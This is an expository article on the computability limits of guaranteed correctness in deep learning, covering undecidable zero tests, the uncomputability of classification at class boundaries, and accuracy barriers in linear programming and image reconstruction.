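# Computability limits on guaranteed correctness and abstention in deep learning on digital computers

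## Computing with real numbers on a digital computer

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, however long it takes. It developed in the 1930s from questions about whole numbers and formal proofs. Mostly since 2021, mathematicians and engineers have applied it to deep learning, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. In deep learning, a computer adjusts the numerical parameters of a large formula (a neural network) until the formula fits a collection of examples. Many tasks for neural networks involve quantities that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel or the distance to the car ahead, which mathematicians describe with real numbers. A typical real number has infinitely many digits, but a digital computer can handle only finitely many, so it works with approximations throughout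 these tasks.

Can a learning system on a digital computer be proven to give only right answers, or at least to flag the wrong ones? Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, ask whether it is feasible to demand "hard" performance guarantees of deep learning, meaning guarantees that cover every admissible input. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, require that each output come with a worst-case bound on its distance from the true answer, which the user can set as small as they like.

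Good average performance does not guarantee correctness on every input. For a network that turns scanner measurements into medical images, a guarantee would be a proved statement such as "for every possible set of measurements, no pixel is off by more than 0.01". An excellent average over ten thousand test scans covers only those scans and, under statistical assumptions, most scans like them. The next image could still be badly wrong with no outward sign. As Boche and colleagues note, testing is designed to falsify a system on specific instances, so it cannot establish a global guarantee. Existence theorems are not enough either. Approximation theory proves for many tasks that some network comes arbitrarily close to the true answer, but such a proof need not include a procedure for finding that network or for measuring how far off a given network is.

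### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no procedure can do a certain job requires an exact definition of a procedure. The standard definition comes from Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite list of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. At each step the machine reads one square. Its current state and the square's contents determine what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. One of Turing's first examples has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, with a blank square after each figure.

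Turing defended the definition by analysing what a person does when computing with pencil and paper. He restricted the alphabet to finitely many symbols because an infinite alphabet would include symbols that differ by arbitrarily small amounts. He showed how to write a machine's whole table as a whole number, so that one machine can take the description of another as its input. He then constructed a universal machine, which reproduces the output of any machine whose description is written on its tape. Below, "program" and "Turing machine" mean the same thing.

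The Turing machine model puts no limit on time, memory or energy, and it assumes that the machine makes no errors. If no Turing machine can solve a problem, then a faster or larger digital computer cannot solve it either. Unlike the model, real hardware also rounds numbers to a fixed grid, which has separate consequences.

The best-known problem that no program can solve is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof. Suppose some program H always solves this problem correctly. Then we can write a program Q that takes the text of a program p as input and calls H to find out whether p would stop when given its own text. If H returns "yes", Q enters an endless loop; if H returns "no", Q stops. When Q is run on its own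 text, it therefore stops exactly when it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for each program and a column for each program used as an input, and each cell contains "stops" or "runs forever". For every program p, Q's entry in column p is the opposite of p's own entry there, which is on the diagonal. Q therefore differs from every program in the table, even though Q is a program and should have a row.

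If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it for a finite time, but if it never halts, we cannot confirm that by running it, however long we wait. This asymmetry in the halting problem recurs often in computing with real numbers.

Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu think this is defensible only with qualifications, because Turing's machines run forever by design and the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. Turing proved that no program can determine whether a given machine ever prints a given symbol, a problem that is easy to translate into the halting problem and back. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) traces this history in detail.

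### Numbers as streams of approximations

Turing called a real number computable if some machine prints its digits one after another, and he showed that π, e and all real algebraic numbers (the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients) are computable. Most real numbers are not, because there are only countably many programs, meaning that they can be arranged in a single list. All but countably many reals therefore have no program that computes them (Braverman and Cook, 2008, *Computing over the Reals*).

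Digits are an awkward format for computing with real numbers. Suppose we add 0.222… and 0.777…, where a program supplies the digits of each number one at a time. As long as every pair of digits adds up to nine, a program for addition cannot safely print even the first digit of the sum, however many digits it has read. If the first pair that breaks this pattern adds up to ten or more, a carry runs all the way back and the sum begins with 1.000; if it adds up to less than nine, the sum begins with 0.999. Hamkins and Nenu show that no program for adding digit streams avoids this problem, so addition would be uncomputable in this format.

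The remedy is to replace digits with approximations that have a stated error. A *representation* of a real number x is a sequence of rational numbers q₁, q₂, q₃, … such that qₖ lies within 2⁻ᵏ of x for every k. A number is *computable* if some program generates a representation of it. A program can then compute x + y to within 2⁻ᵏ by adding approximations of x and y that are each within 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace the idea to Émile Borel in 1912 and report that Turing moved away from plain digits in a 1937 correction. The digit and approximation definitions make the same numbers computable, but they differ in what a program can do with such a number as input.

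The definition needs its error bound because a procedure can get ever closer to a number without there being any way to compute how close it has got. Ernst Specker constructed a sequence that behaves this way in 1949. In one version, a computer runs all programs, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, side by side. It starts with a total of 0 and adds 2⁻ᵖ whenever program p halts. The total never falls and never exceeds 1, so it converges, and each partial total is a fraction. Yet no program can compute the limit, because a computable bound on the remaining error would solve the halting problem. Once the total was known to be less than 2⁻ᵖ from its limit, a program p that had not yet halted never would, since its halting would add a full 2⁻ᵖ.

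### Computable functions

A function is computable if a program can turn approximations of the input into approximations of the output, to any precision the user requests. Braverman and Cook give the example of eˣ for x between −1 and 1. Suppose the user wants an error below 2⁻ⁿ, with n at least 4. The program sums the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … up to the term in xⁿ, which leaves an error below 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. It calculates from n how precisely it needs x, and requests x to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾, which changes the sum by less than 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. Rounding in the arithmetic may add another 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. The three errors add up to less than 2⁻ⁿ, so the program never needs the exact value of x.

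Formally, a function f is *Borel-Turing computable* if a single program turns every representation of every computable input x into a representation of f(x). Below, "computable" has this meaning unless qualified. Sums, products, quotients with a nonzero denominator, square roots, exponentials, logarithms, absolute values and the larger of two numbers are all computable.

Stefan Banach and Stanisław Mazur studied a less demanding notion in the 1930s. A sequence of real numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, … is computable if a single program, given n and k, returns a rational number within 2⁻ᵏ of xₙ. (It is not enough for each term to be computable on its own, since there might be no single program that covers them all.) A function is *Banach-Mazur computable* if it maps every computable sequence of inputs to a computable sequence of outputs. No single program has to do the conversion for all inputs. Every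 Borel-Turing computable function is Banach-Mazur computable, but Peter Hertling constructed a Banach-Mazur computable function f for which no program converts programs for x into programs for f(x).

Banach-Mazur computability is a weak requirement, so proving that a function does not meet it is a stronger negative result than proving that the function is not Borel-Turing computable. A function that is not Borel-Turing computable may still be computable in some weaker sense. According to Boche and colleagues, a function that is not Banach-Mazur computable is not computable on a digital machine under any other reasonable definition either. They limit this claim to problems with one correct answer per input. When several answers are equally correct, as often happens in optimisation, the notions can no longer be ranked from weaker to stronger.

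### Why no program can test for zero

Deciding whether a real number equals zero is the simplest problem that no program can solve in this setting. If a program reads the digits of x one by one and the first million are zeros, x may be zero, or the next digit may be a 1. A program that always answers has to stop reading at some point, and a later digit can make its answer wrong.

In terms of representations the argument goes like this.

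1. Suppose a program Z takes any representation and always stops with the correct verdict, "zero" or "not zero".
2. Give Z the representation 0, 0, 0, … of the number 0. Z must stop and return "zero". By then it has read only finitely many approximations, say the first j.
3. Now take the number 2⁻ʲ, and represent it by j zeros followed by 2⁻ʲ repeated forever. This is a legitimate representation, because 0 lies within 2⁻ᵏ of 2⁻ʲ for every k up to j.
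4. Z reads the same j zeros as before and returns "zero". The number is not zero, so Z is wrong.

A zero test is also impossible if it can inspect the program that generates x, and not just its output. For any program p, let xₚ be the number whose k-th approximation is 0 if p has not halted within k steps, and 2⁻ᵗ if p halted at step t, with t at most k. These approximations respect the error bound, and a program that produces them can be constructed from p. The number xₚ is zero exactly when p never halts, so a zero test that worked from source code would solve the halting problem. The same numbers rule out the zero test in the Banach-Mazur sense. Listed for all programs p, they form a computable sequence, but a function equal to 1 at zero and 0 elsewhere would turn that sequence into a list of answers to the halting problem, which no program can generate.

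Here too, half of the task is easy, because if x is not zero, some approximation will eventually satisfy |qₖ| > 2⁻ᵏ, which proves that x is not zero and determines its sign. Borel remarked on this problem in 1912, and the logician H. Gordon Rice later proved that no program can decide whether two computable numbers are equal. The difficulty arises with numbers known only through approximations, since two fractions written out as numerator and denominator are trivial to compare.

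A program can always test approximately whether a real number x is close to zero. Given a tolerance ε, it obtains an approximation q of x with an error of at most ε/8. If |q| is below 3ε/4, it returns "|x| is less than ε"; otherwise it returns "|x| is greater than ε/2". The returned statement is always true. But when |x| is between ε/2 and ε, both statements are true, and which one the program returns can depend on the representation of x it receives. So the program is not a yes/no test, which would have to give the same answer for every representation of a number.

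### Computable functions are continuous

The zero test fails because its correct answer jumps at a point, while the approximations a program has read at any stage only place the input near that point. The same reasoning excludes every function with a jump. Let f be a computable function and x an input, represented by approximations qₖ that each lie within 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ of x, half the allowed error. To compute f(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ, the program reads finitely many approximations, say the first j, and returns a rational number r. Any number y within 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ of x has a representation that starts with the same j approximations, since they are also close enough to y. The program therefore returns the same r for y. Since r is within 2⁻ⁿ of both f(x) and f(y), these two values differ by at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. This holds for every n, so f is continuous at x.

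Borel stated that a function can be computable only if it is continuous at all computable values. *Computability Models* (2022) credits a modern version to Mark Braverman and Michael Yampolsky and concludes that step functions, and tests such as x = 0 or x > 0, are not computable. Mazur proved that even Banach-Mazur computable functions are continuous on the computable numbers. A function with a single jump at a computable input is therefore not computable even in this weakest sense, and many impossibility proofs about learning systems rely on finding such a jump.

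Applying the theorem requires specifying which inputs count. Boche and colleagues give the example of a function that equals 1 at every computable number between 0 and 1 and 0 at every other number in that interval. The function is discontinuous everywhere on the interval, but a program that always returns 1 is correct on every input it can receive, because those inputs are all computable. Continuity is also necessary for computability but not sufficient. John Myhill found a computable function whose derivative is continuous but not computable.

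### Decidable and semi-decidable sets

A set is *decidable* if some program halts on every admissible input and correctly reports whether the input belongs to the set. It is *semi-decidable* if some program confirms every member in finite time but may run forever on non-members. The set of program-input pairs for which the program halts on the input is semi-decidable but not decidable. If a set and its complement are both semi-decidable, then the set is decidable, because a program can run the two confirming programs in parallel until one of them finishes.

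The nonzero computable real numbers form a semi-decidable set. The set containing only zero is not semi-decidable, because otherwise the programs that confirm membership in the two sets could be combined into a zero test, which is impossible. The continuity theorem implies that the only decidable sets of computable reals are the empty set and the whole set. Deciding membership in a set means computing the function that is 1 on the set and 0 off it, and when every computable number is an admissible input, this function jumps somewhere unless the set is empty or contains everything. Even the set of positive numbers is therefore undecidable. Boche and colleagues observe that undecidability is far scarcer for whole numbers because a program receives them exactly. A program can decide, for example, whether a whole number is even or prime.

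Whether a problem is decidable can depend on which inputs are admissible. For example, if every admissible x is at least 0.1 away from zero, a single approximation accurate to within 0.05 is enough to determine the sign of x, so the positive inputs are decidable.

### Networks, training and two kinds of failure

A feedforward neural network computes its output layer by layer. Its *architecture* is a list of layer sizes N₀, N₁, …, Nₘ, where N₀ is the number of input values and Nₘ the number of output values. Each layer j has a table of numbers Aⱼ (its weights) and a list of numbers bⱼ (its biases), and it transforms the incoming list of values x into Tⱼ(x) = Aⱼx + bⱼ. Between layers, the network applies a fixed function σ, the *activation*, to each value separately. The function that the whole network computes is

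Tₘ ∘ σ ∘ Tₘ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T₁,

where the small circles mean "applied after". A common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative values by 0 and leaves the others alone. With ReLU, the architecture 1, 2, 1 is enough to compute the absolute value of x: the two middle units hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output adds them up. This tiny network has seven parameters, four of them in the middle layer and three at the output.

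ReLU can be computed without the undecidable test of whether its input x is positive, even though a programmer might write it as a branch on the sign. Applying ReLU to each approximation qₖ gives an approximation of ReLU(x) with no larger error. Near zero, the sign of x hardly matters because the two branches of ReLU meet there.

More generally, if a network's weights and biases are computable numbers and its activation σ is a computable function, then the network is a computable function, because it consists of additions, multiplications and applications of σ. A computer can therefore evaluate it at any computable input with a proved bound on the error. This bound limits the distance between the computer's output and the network's exact value, but it does not guarantee that the exact value is the right answer to the user's problem. Any obstacle to that guarantee must lie in the task itself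 or in the training that produced the weights.

Training starts from a dataset of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the correct output for the input xᵢ. A training algorithm typically begins with random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a *loss*, such as the average squared distance between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Boche and colleagues define a learning algorithm more generally, as a computable function that takes a dataset and returns the weights and biases of a network with a fixed architecture. A theorem about all such functions therefore applies however the optimisation is done, including by methods not yet invented. The continuity theorem also applies to these functions, so the weights they return must vary continuously with the data.

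Boche and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish two kinds of failure. A problem suffers from *Type 1 failure* if it has no computable solver, meaning that for every algorithm there is an instance of the problem on which the algorithm is not guaranteed to give a correct solution. The zero test is an example, and researchers have found others in optimisation, information theory, financial mathematics and the reconstruction of images from measurements. A problem suffers from *Type 2 failure* if for every learning algorithm there is an instance such that, whatever dataset the algorithm receives from that instance, the network it returns is not guaranteed to be a correct solver. More data therefore does not help. Type 1 failure implies Type 2 failure, because a solver that does not exist cannot be learned. More surprisingly, for some problems a correct network with computable weights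 exists, yet every training algorithm fails to find such a network for some instance.

The order of the quantifiers in both definitions means that the bad instance can depend on the algorithm, so neither definition implies that a single instance defeats every algorithm. In the argument about zero, for example, the number 2⁻ʲ depended on how far the program Z read. A second program that reads a little further handles that number correctly but fails on a smaller one. The definitions also don't measure how often an algorithm fails. A program that reads a thousand approximations and then guesses "zero" if they are all compatible with zero is wrong only for nonzero numbers of size at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹, which a user may never encounter. This program is useful even though it has a Type 1 failure and lacks a proof of correctness that covers every input.

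## Why exact classification fails at the boundary between classes

Classification is among the most common uses of deep learning, and it nearly always suffers from Type 1 failure when inputs vary continuously. A classifier is a function f that assigns one of the labels 1, …, C to each admissible input. The admissible inputs form a set D, the *domain*, and each is a list of d real numbers. For greyscale images with h rows and w columns of pixels, D might contain every h × w table of brightness values between 0 and 255. Boche and colleagues ask when a program can return the correct label for every computable input in D. (Below, "input" means a computable member of D.) Allowing approximate labels does not make the task easier, because labels are whole numbers and any output less than ½ away from the correct label identifies it.

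### Classes that a program can confirm

The function f is computable exactly when each class is semi-decidable within D. The confirming program for a class must stop on every member and never confirm any other input in D, but its behaviour outside D doesn't matter. To label an input, we run the C confirming programs in parallel until one confirms it, which exactly one will do because the input belongs to exactly one class. Conversely, a program for f can confirm membership in a class, such as class 3, by computing the label and stopping if it is 3.

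For the same reason that computable functions are continuous, a program that confirms an input x also confirms every input in some small ball around x (in one dimension, an interval). So a class is semi-decidable within D exactly when a program can list balls, with rational centres and radii, that together cover the class and contain no input from any other class. *On computable learning of continuous features* (Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues, 2021) uses lists of this kind to define computable functions on a subset of a space.

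An input x is a *boundary input* if there are inputs of another class arbitrarily close to it. Every ball that contains x then also contains some of those inputs, so no permissible ball covers x, and the class of x is not semi-decidable. A single boundary input therefore makes a classifier uncomputable.

Boche and colleagues give a simple example without boundary inputs. Class 1 is the interval (0, 1), class 2 is the interval (2, 3), and D contains nothing else. A program only has to check whether the input is smaller or larger than 1.5. One approximation of the input with an error of at most ¼ is enough, because it lies below 1.25 for inputs in class 1 and above 1.75 for inputs in class 2.

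### On a connected domain, only constant classifiers are computable

If D is a single interval, a computable classifier must give every input the same label. We can prove this by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. Suppose a program M always returns the correct label and two inputs have different labels. Each label holds on a small interval around its input, so there are rational numbers a < b in D with different labels.

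1. Run M on the midpoint m of a and b. The midpoint is in D because D is an interval, so M returns its label in finite time.
2. If m has the same label as a, replace a by m. Otherwise replace b by m. The endpoints still have different labels, and the distance between them has halved.
3. Repeat this forever. The endpoints close in on a single number c in D. This number is computable, because the current distance between the endpoints bounds the error at every step.
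4. M must therefore label c too, and that label must hold for all inputs in some small interval around c. But this interval contains left endpoints with the original label of a and right endpoints with other labels, which is a contradiction.

The argument extends to images. Take a picture labelled "cat" and a picture labelled "dog", both with rational brightness values, and blend them pixel by pixel in the proportions 1 − t and t. Every blend has brightness values between 0 and 255, so it belongs to D, and bisection on t works as before. No program can compute an exact rule for telling cats from dogs on this domain, whatever labels the rule gives to the blends. (Digitised images, whose brightness takes only 256 values, are a different case because there are only finitely many of them.)

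Boche and colleagues give a shorter argument, that a non-constant labelling jumps somewhere, whereas computable functions are continuous. That argument misses a case that bisection covers. Let s be the limit of Specker's sequence, a number between 0 and 1 that no program can compute, and label each x in (0, 1) by whether it lies below or above s. No program can receive s as an input, so no input lies on the boundary and the labelling is continuous at every input. Yet a program for the labels would let us compute s by bisection, so no such program exists. The class below s is still semi-decidable, because for any x below s, one of Specker's partial totals eventually exceeds x, but no program can confirm every x above s.

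A neural network classifier computes a score for each label, then selects the label with the highest score. Boche and colleagues locate the failure in the selection step; the network that computes the scores need not be the obstacle. With two labels, this step has to determine the sign of the difference between their scores. Because the scores are continuous functions of the input, if the network favours "cat" for one picture and "dog" for another, some blend of the two pictures receives exactly equal scores.

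### Classes at distance zero

The distance between two classes is the greatest lower bound on the distances between a member of one and a member of the other. A classifier can be computable even if two of its classes are at distance zero, so Proposition 3.5 of Boche and colleagues, which rules this out for an arbitrary domain, is false as stated. For example, let class 1 be (0, 1) and class 2 be (1, 2), and leave the number 1 out of the domain. The distance is zero because members of the two classes, such as 0.999 and 1.001, can be arbitrarily close together. A program can still classify every input correctly, because it can always find the sign of a nonzero number, here the input minus 1. It reads approximations qₖ of the input until one differs from 1 by more than 2⁻ᵏ, then returns 1 if qₖ is below 1 and 2 if qₖ is above 1.

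The same conclusion follows from the characterisation by semi-decidable classes, which Boche and colleagues state two paragraphs earlier. A lemma in *Computability of the Zero-Error Capacity of Noisy Channels* (2020) supplies the two confirming programs, with 0 in place of 1. Exact classification would have failed only if the missing point had been included.

The mistake in Proposition 3.5 seems to come from a dropped condition. The paper introduces the proposition as a summary of the preceding remarks, and its appendix of proofs does not cover it. Those remarks concern connected domains, but the proposition allows any domain. A correct version requires the domain to contain a boundary input. If we put the number 1 back in the domain and give it either label, the classifier is no longer computable.

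Removing points from the domain can make complicated classifiers computable. On the whole interval (0, 1), no program can compute the tenth binary digit of x, because the digit changes abruptly at certain fractions. Ackerman and colleagues mention the irrational numbers as an example of a domain. If the domain D contains only irrational numbers from this interval, every input lies strictly between two neighbouring fractions of this kind, and a program can find those two fractions and so determine the digit.

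If there is a positive distance between classes, a fixed precision is enough for every input. When inputs with different labels are at least δ apart, an approximation with an error below δ/2 is compatible with only one label. The touching intervals (0, 1) and (1, 2) have no such fixed precision. The program above needs at most 4 approximations for the input 1.25 and at most 21 for 1.000001. It always stops, but no number k of approximations is enough for all inputs, because 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ and 1 + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ can both have a representation that starts with k ones.

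If the domain is also bounded, a positive distance between the classes guarantees that the classifier is computable, because a finite table can store the right label for each cell of a sufficiently fine grid. On an unbounded domain, the table may have to be infinite, and there may be no program that can generate it. For example, if all programs are numbered, the numbers of programs that halt and the numbers of programs that never halt form two classes at distance 1. A program that separated these classes would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

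### Finding the classifier from a description of the classes

In the examples so far, a programmer who knows the classes can build that knowledge into the program. It is harder to write one program that constructs a classifier from any description of two classes. In *Turing Meets Machine Learning: Uncomputability of Zero-Error Classifiers*, Boche, Böck and colleagues (2023) describe each class as the support of a smooth function, which is the region where the function is nonzero together with the region's edge. They use this as a simple model of support-vector machines, which separate two classes by a flat surface. They investigate whether a program can compute the distance between two separated supports, or a surface that separates them.

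A one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Suppose f is nonzero between 0 and 1, g is nonzero between 3 and 4, and a program has to find a threshold between the two supports. It reads finitely many approximations of f and g and returns the threshold to within 0.05.

- If the returned value is 2 or more, add to g a bump between 1.8 and 2.2, so low that the approximations read so far do not reveal it. The threshold should now be below 1.8, so the program is wrong.
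- If the returned value is less than 2, add the bump to f instead. The threshold should now be above 2.2, and the program is wrong again.

However low the bump is, it also reduces the distance between the supports from 2 to 0.8, so no program can compute this distance either. The supports are at least 0.8 apart in every version of the example, so a guaranteed gap between classes is of limited use to a program that has to find where the classes are.

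### Adding a class for "none of the above"

Many applications need a classifier to recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as a new kind of object or a distorted image. Boche and colleagues model this by extending the classifier to a larger, connected domain, where it keeps the old labels and gives every other input a new label, C + 1. The extended classifier is not constant on this connected domain, so it is not computable, even if the original classifier was.

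In the example with the classes (0, 1) and (2, 3), let the new domain be the interval from −1 to 4. A program can still confirm every member of the two old classes. It cannot do the same for the new class, which contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, because each of these has members of an old class arbitrarily close to it. Boche and colleagues therefore regard Type 1 failure as unavoidable in sufficiently general classification problems.

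The task becomes solvable again if the user accepts some tolerance. For example, the user might accept either the nearest old label or "none of the above" for inputs that are outside the old classes but less than 0.1 away from one of them. A program can then compute the distance from the input to the nearest old class with an error of at most 0.04, and return "none of the above" if the result exceeds 0.05. It accepts every member of the old classes and rejects everything at least 0.1 away. For inputs between these two cases, the label may depend on the representation, as with the approximate test for zero.

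### How much the boundary matters

One objection is that boundary inputs are too rare to matter. If the labels on (0, 2) change only at 1, for example, a number drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being exactly 1. Boundary inputs also often have no true label. An even blend of a cat and a dog isn't clearly one or the other, so calling it either hardly seems a mistake.

If boundary inputs have no correct label, we can remove them from the domain, and the impossibility proof based on them no longer applies. The problem is then like that of the intervals (0, 1) and (1, 2), for which a correct program exists. *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning* (Crook, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) similarly allows a classifier to give no answer for some inputs. In its example, a support-vector machine returns one label on each side of the separating surface and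 nothing on the surface itself. Boche and colleagues reply that such results assume a computable classification setting, which is not always available.

Giving no answer here means running forever without notifying the user, who cannot tell a boundary input from one that needs more time. When an answer is due by a deadline, inputs near the boundary are also affected. A braking system with time for only twenty approximations has to guess whenever the twentieth is within 2⁻²⁰ of the boundary, because either label is still possible. The failure therefore affects a band of inputs that do have true labels, although each further approximation halves the band's width. If the inputs are spread evenly, this also halves the chance of an error, and the objection is then convincing for anyone who can accept rare errors, but it does not make it possible to guarantee a correct answer for every input.

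Sensor error makes the band around the boundary harder to shrink. If a camera measures brightness with an error of up to 0.01, longer computation does not reduce that error, so some inputs near the boundary remain ambiguous. This limit comes from the measurement and would remain even on a computer that handled real numbers exactly.

A boundary can also contain a large share of the inputs. Remove the middle quarter from the interval [0, 1], then an interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each remaining piece, then intervals of length 1/64, and so on. The removed intervals have a total length of ½, so the points that are never removed also make up half of the original interval. These remaining points contain no interval, so every computable one among them is a boundary input. No program can confirm that such a point belongs to the remaining set. But a program can check only the first n rounds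 of removals and guess "remaining" if it cannot show that the point was removed. It can then be wrong only near the edges of the intervals removed in those rounds, or on the intervals removed later. The later intervals have a total length of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and extra precision makes the uncertain strips at the edges as narrow as we like. A program can therefore be right on nearly all inputs even when half of them lie on the boundary, though it cannot prove its answer for any particular boundary input.

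## Accuracy limits in optimisation and image reconstruction

A list of real numbers, unlike a label, can be slightly wrong and still useful, so the relevant question is how small an error a program can guarantee. If the correct answer jumps at some input, the size of the jump limits how small this error can be. Such jumps are common in optimisation, and many methods reconstruct images from measurements by solving an optimisation problem.

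### A linear program whose solution jumps

In a linear program, the task is to minimise a weighted sum of unknown numbers that must satisfy linear equations and must not be negative. Consider

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0,

where a₁ and a₂ are positive. Each unit of x₁ adds 1 to the total and a₁ to the left side of the equation, so the cheapest solution uses only the unknown with the larger coefficient. It is (1/a₁, 0) if a₁ is larger and (0, 1/a₂) if a₂ is larger. If both coefficients are ½, the equation becomes x₁ + x₂ = 2, and every point on the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2) is optimal. The slightest difference between the coefficients leaves only one end.

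Suppose a program reads approximations of a₁ and a₂ and returns a point that should be close to an optimal one.

1. Give the program the representation ½, ½, ½, … for both coefficients. It reads at most the first j approximations of each, where we can take j to be at least 2, and returns some point r.
2. If a₁ = ½ and a₂ = ½ − 2⁻ʲ, the only solution is (2, 0). If a₁ = ½ − 2⁻ʲ and a₂ = ½, the only solution is (0, 2).
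3. Both of these inputs have representations that start with j copies of ½ for each coefficient, so the program returns r for both.
4. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are 2√2 apart, so r is at least √2 away from one of them.

Therefore, no program can guarantee an error below √2. The argument assumes only that the program has read a finite part of its input, so it would apply even to a hypothetical machine that could solve the halting problem.

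The *breakdown epsilon* of a problem is the largest ε for which no algorithm can keep its error below ε on every input. If we allow all inputs whose larger coefficient is exactly ½, the breakdown epsilon is √2. A program can achieve this error by always returning the midpoint (1, 1), which is never further than √2 from a solution. If we allow only inputs whose coefficients differ by at least 0.01, the breakdown epsilon is zero, because a single good approximation of each coefficient identifies the larger one.

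In this problem, a program can compute the smallest possible total, 1 divided by the larger coefficient, to any precision, but it cannot do the same for a point that attains it. When a₂ is smaller than a₁ by a billionth, the wrong end (0, 2) has the same total as the solution (2, 0) and violates the equation by only two billionths. Someone who only wants a small total could accept either end. In image reconstruction, however, the minimiser is the image itself, so the two ends are different images.

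### Guessing between the ends

A program that flips a coin to choose between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is right with probability at least ½ on every input whose larger coefficient is ½. No randomised program that always stops can guarantee a higher probability for any error level below √2. No point is within such an error of both (2, 0) and (0, 2), so on the tied input the program lands close enough to one of them, say (2, 0), with probability at most ½. For some large j, it almost certainly stops after reading at most j approximations of the tied input. It therefore succeeds with probability at most slightly above ½ on an untied input that has the same first j approximations and the solution (2, 0).

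The limit rises to ⅔ if the program is allowed to run forever. With probability ⅓ each, it returns (2, 0), returns (0, 2), or keeps reading until one coefficient is clearly larger and then returns the corresponding end. On a tied input, both guesses are right, though the third option never stops. On an untied input, the third option and one of the guesses are right.

No program can succeed with probability above ⅔ on every input. Suppose a program succeeds with probability p on every input, and let h be the probability that it stops on the tied input. It must stop to succeed, so h ≥ p. The runs that stop there give the same answer on inputs close enough to the tie, and each answer is right for at most one end. The remaining runs could be right for both ends. Adding the success probabilities for the two ends gives 2p ≤ h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − h ≤ 2 − p, so p ≤ ⅔.

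### Smale's ninth problem with inexact inputs

The ninth of mathematician Stephen Smale's problems for the 21st century concerns linear programming. It asks for an algorithm over the real numbers that decides whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, and finds one if so, in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Leonid Khachiyan had already proved that linear programs with rational inputs can be solved in polynomial time. The known time bounds depend on how many digits the inputs have, so they don't apply to a matrix that contains √2 or a table of cosines.

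Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, study the version in which an algorithm receives only approximations of its input, to whatever precision it requests. "K correct digits" means an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ. For every whole number K above 2, they construct a class of linear programs with all of the following properties.

- No algorithm produces K correct digits on every input. A randomised algorithm that always stops cannot do so with a guaranteed probability above ½. If it may run forever, the best guaranteed probability is exactly ⅔.
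- Some algorithm produces K − 1 correct digits on every input, but there is no time limit that any such algorithm always meets, even for problems of a fixed size.
- Some algorithm produces K − 2 correct digits on every input in polynomial time.

The same theorem holds for two optimisation problems from image reconstruction, basis pursuit and LASSO, with a separate class of inputs for each.

We can build a small class with these three levels for K = 3 by changing the right side of the equation from 1 to b and keeping the larger coefficient at ½. The ends are then (2b, 0) and (0, 2b), and the midpoint (b, b) is about 1.41b from each. The class includes inputs with b = 0.002, with or without ties, and inputs with b = 0.02 without ties.

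- An error of at most 0.001 is impossible to guarantee, because the inputs with b = 0.002 have a breakdown epsilon of 0.0028.
- An error of at most 0.01 is possible. If b = 0.002, the program returns the midpoint. If b = 0.02, it reads until one coefficient is clearly larger and returns the corresponding end. It always stops, but the coefficients can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed number of approximations is enough.
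- An error of at most 0.1 is easy, because the midpoint is always within 0.029 of a solution.

We can move the barrier to any decimal place by choosing b. But a result with "two correct digits" can still have a large error relative to the solution, because the digits are counted by absolute error. For b = 0.002, the solution has length 0.004, and the midpoint misses it by 71% of that length. The theorem also measures absolute error, so a large K does not guarantee that the leading digits of the answer are correct.

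Numerical analysts often blame large errors on poor *conditioning*, which means that small changes in the input cause large changes in the solution. The classes that Bastounis and colleagues construct are well-conditioned by several standard measures. This is possible because these measures concern very small changes. In the linear program, a small enough change to an untied input barely moves the solution. The tied input has a segment of solutions, and every input near it has a solution close to some point of that segment. A program still cannot determine which of these cases applies to its input.

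Bastounis and colleagues also tested linprog, MATLAB's linear programming solver. They used it to minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − g)x₂ = 1, whose solution is (1, 0) for every gap g between 0 and 1. Two of linprog's three algorithms were exact for gaps down to 2⁻²⁴. At 2⁻²⁶ and below, both were off by 1.4, the distance from (1, 0) to the wrong endpoint, (0, 1). The third algorithm moved towards the midpoint, with an error of 0.71 at 2⁻³⁰. In every case linprog reported success. The theorem does not make these failures unavoidable, because the computer stores both coefficients exactly and a direct comparison would find the larger one. The solver presumably treats such small differences as zero, but it goes wrong in the same place as the program in the proof.

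### Recovering an image from too few measurements

In an inverse problem, the task is to recover an object x from measurements

y = Ax + e,

where x is a list of N numbers such as the pixels of an image, A is a known table with m rows and N columns that describes the measuring device, and e is noise. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A computes some of the image's spatial frequencies. Measuring fewer of them shortens the scan, so m is often much smaller than N, and infinitely many images then fit the measurements.

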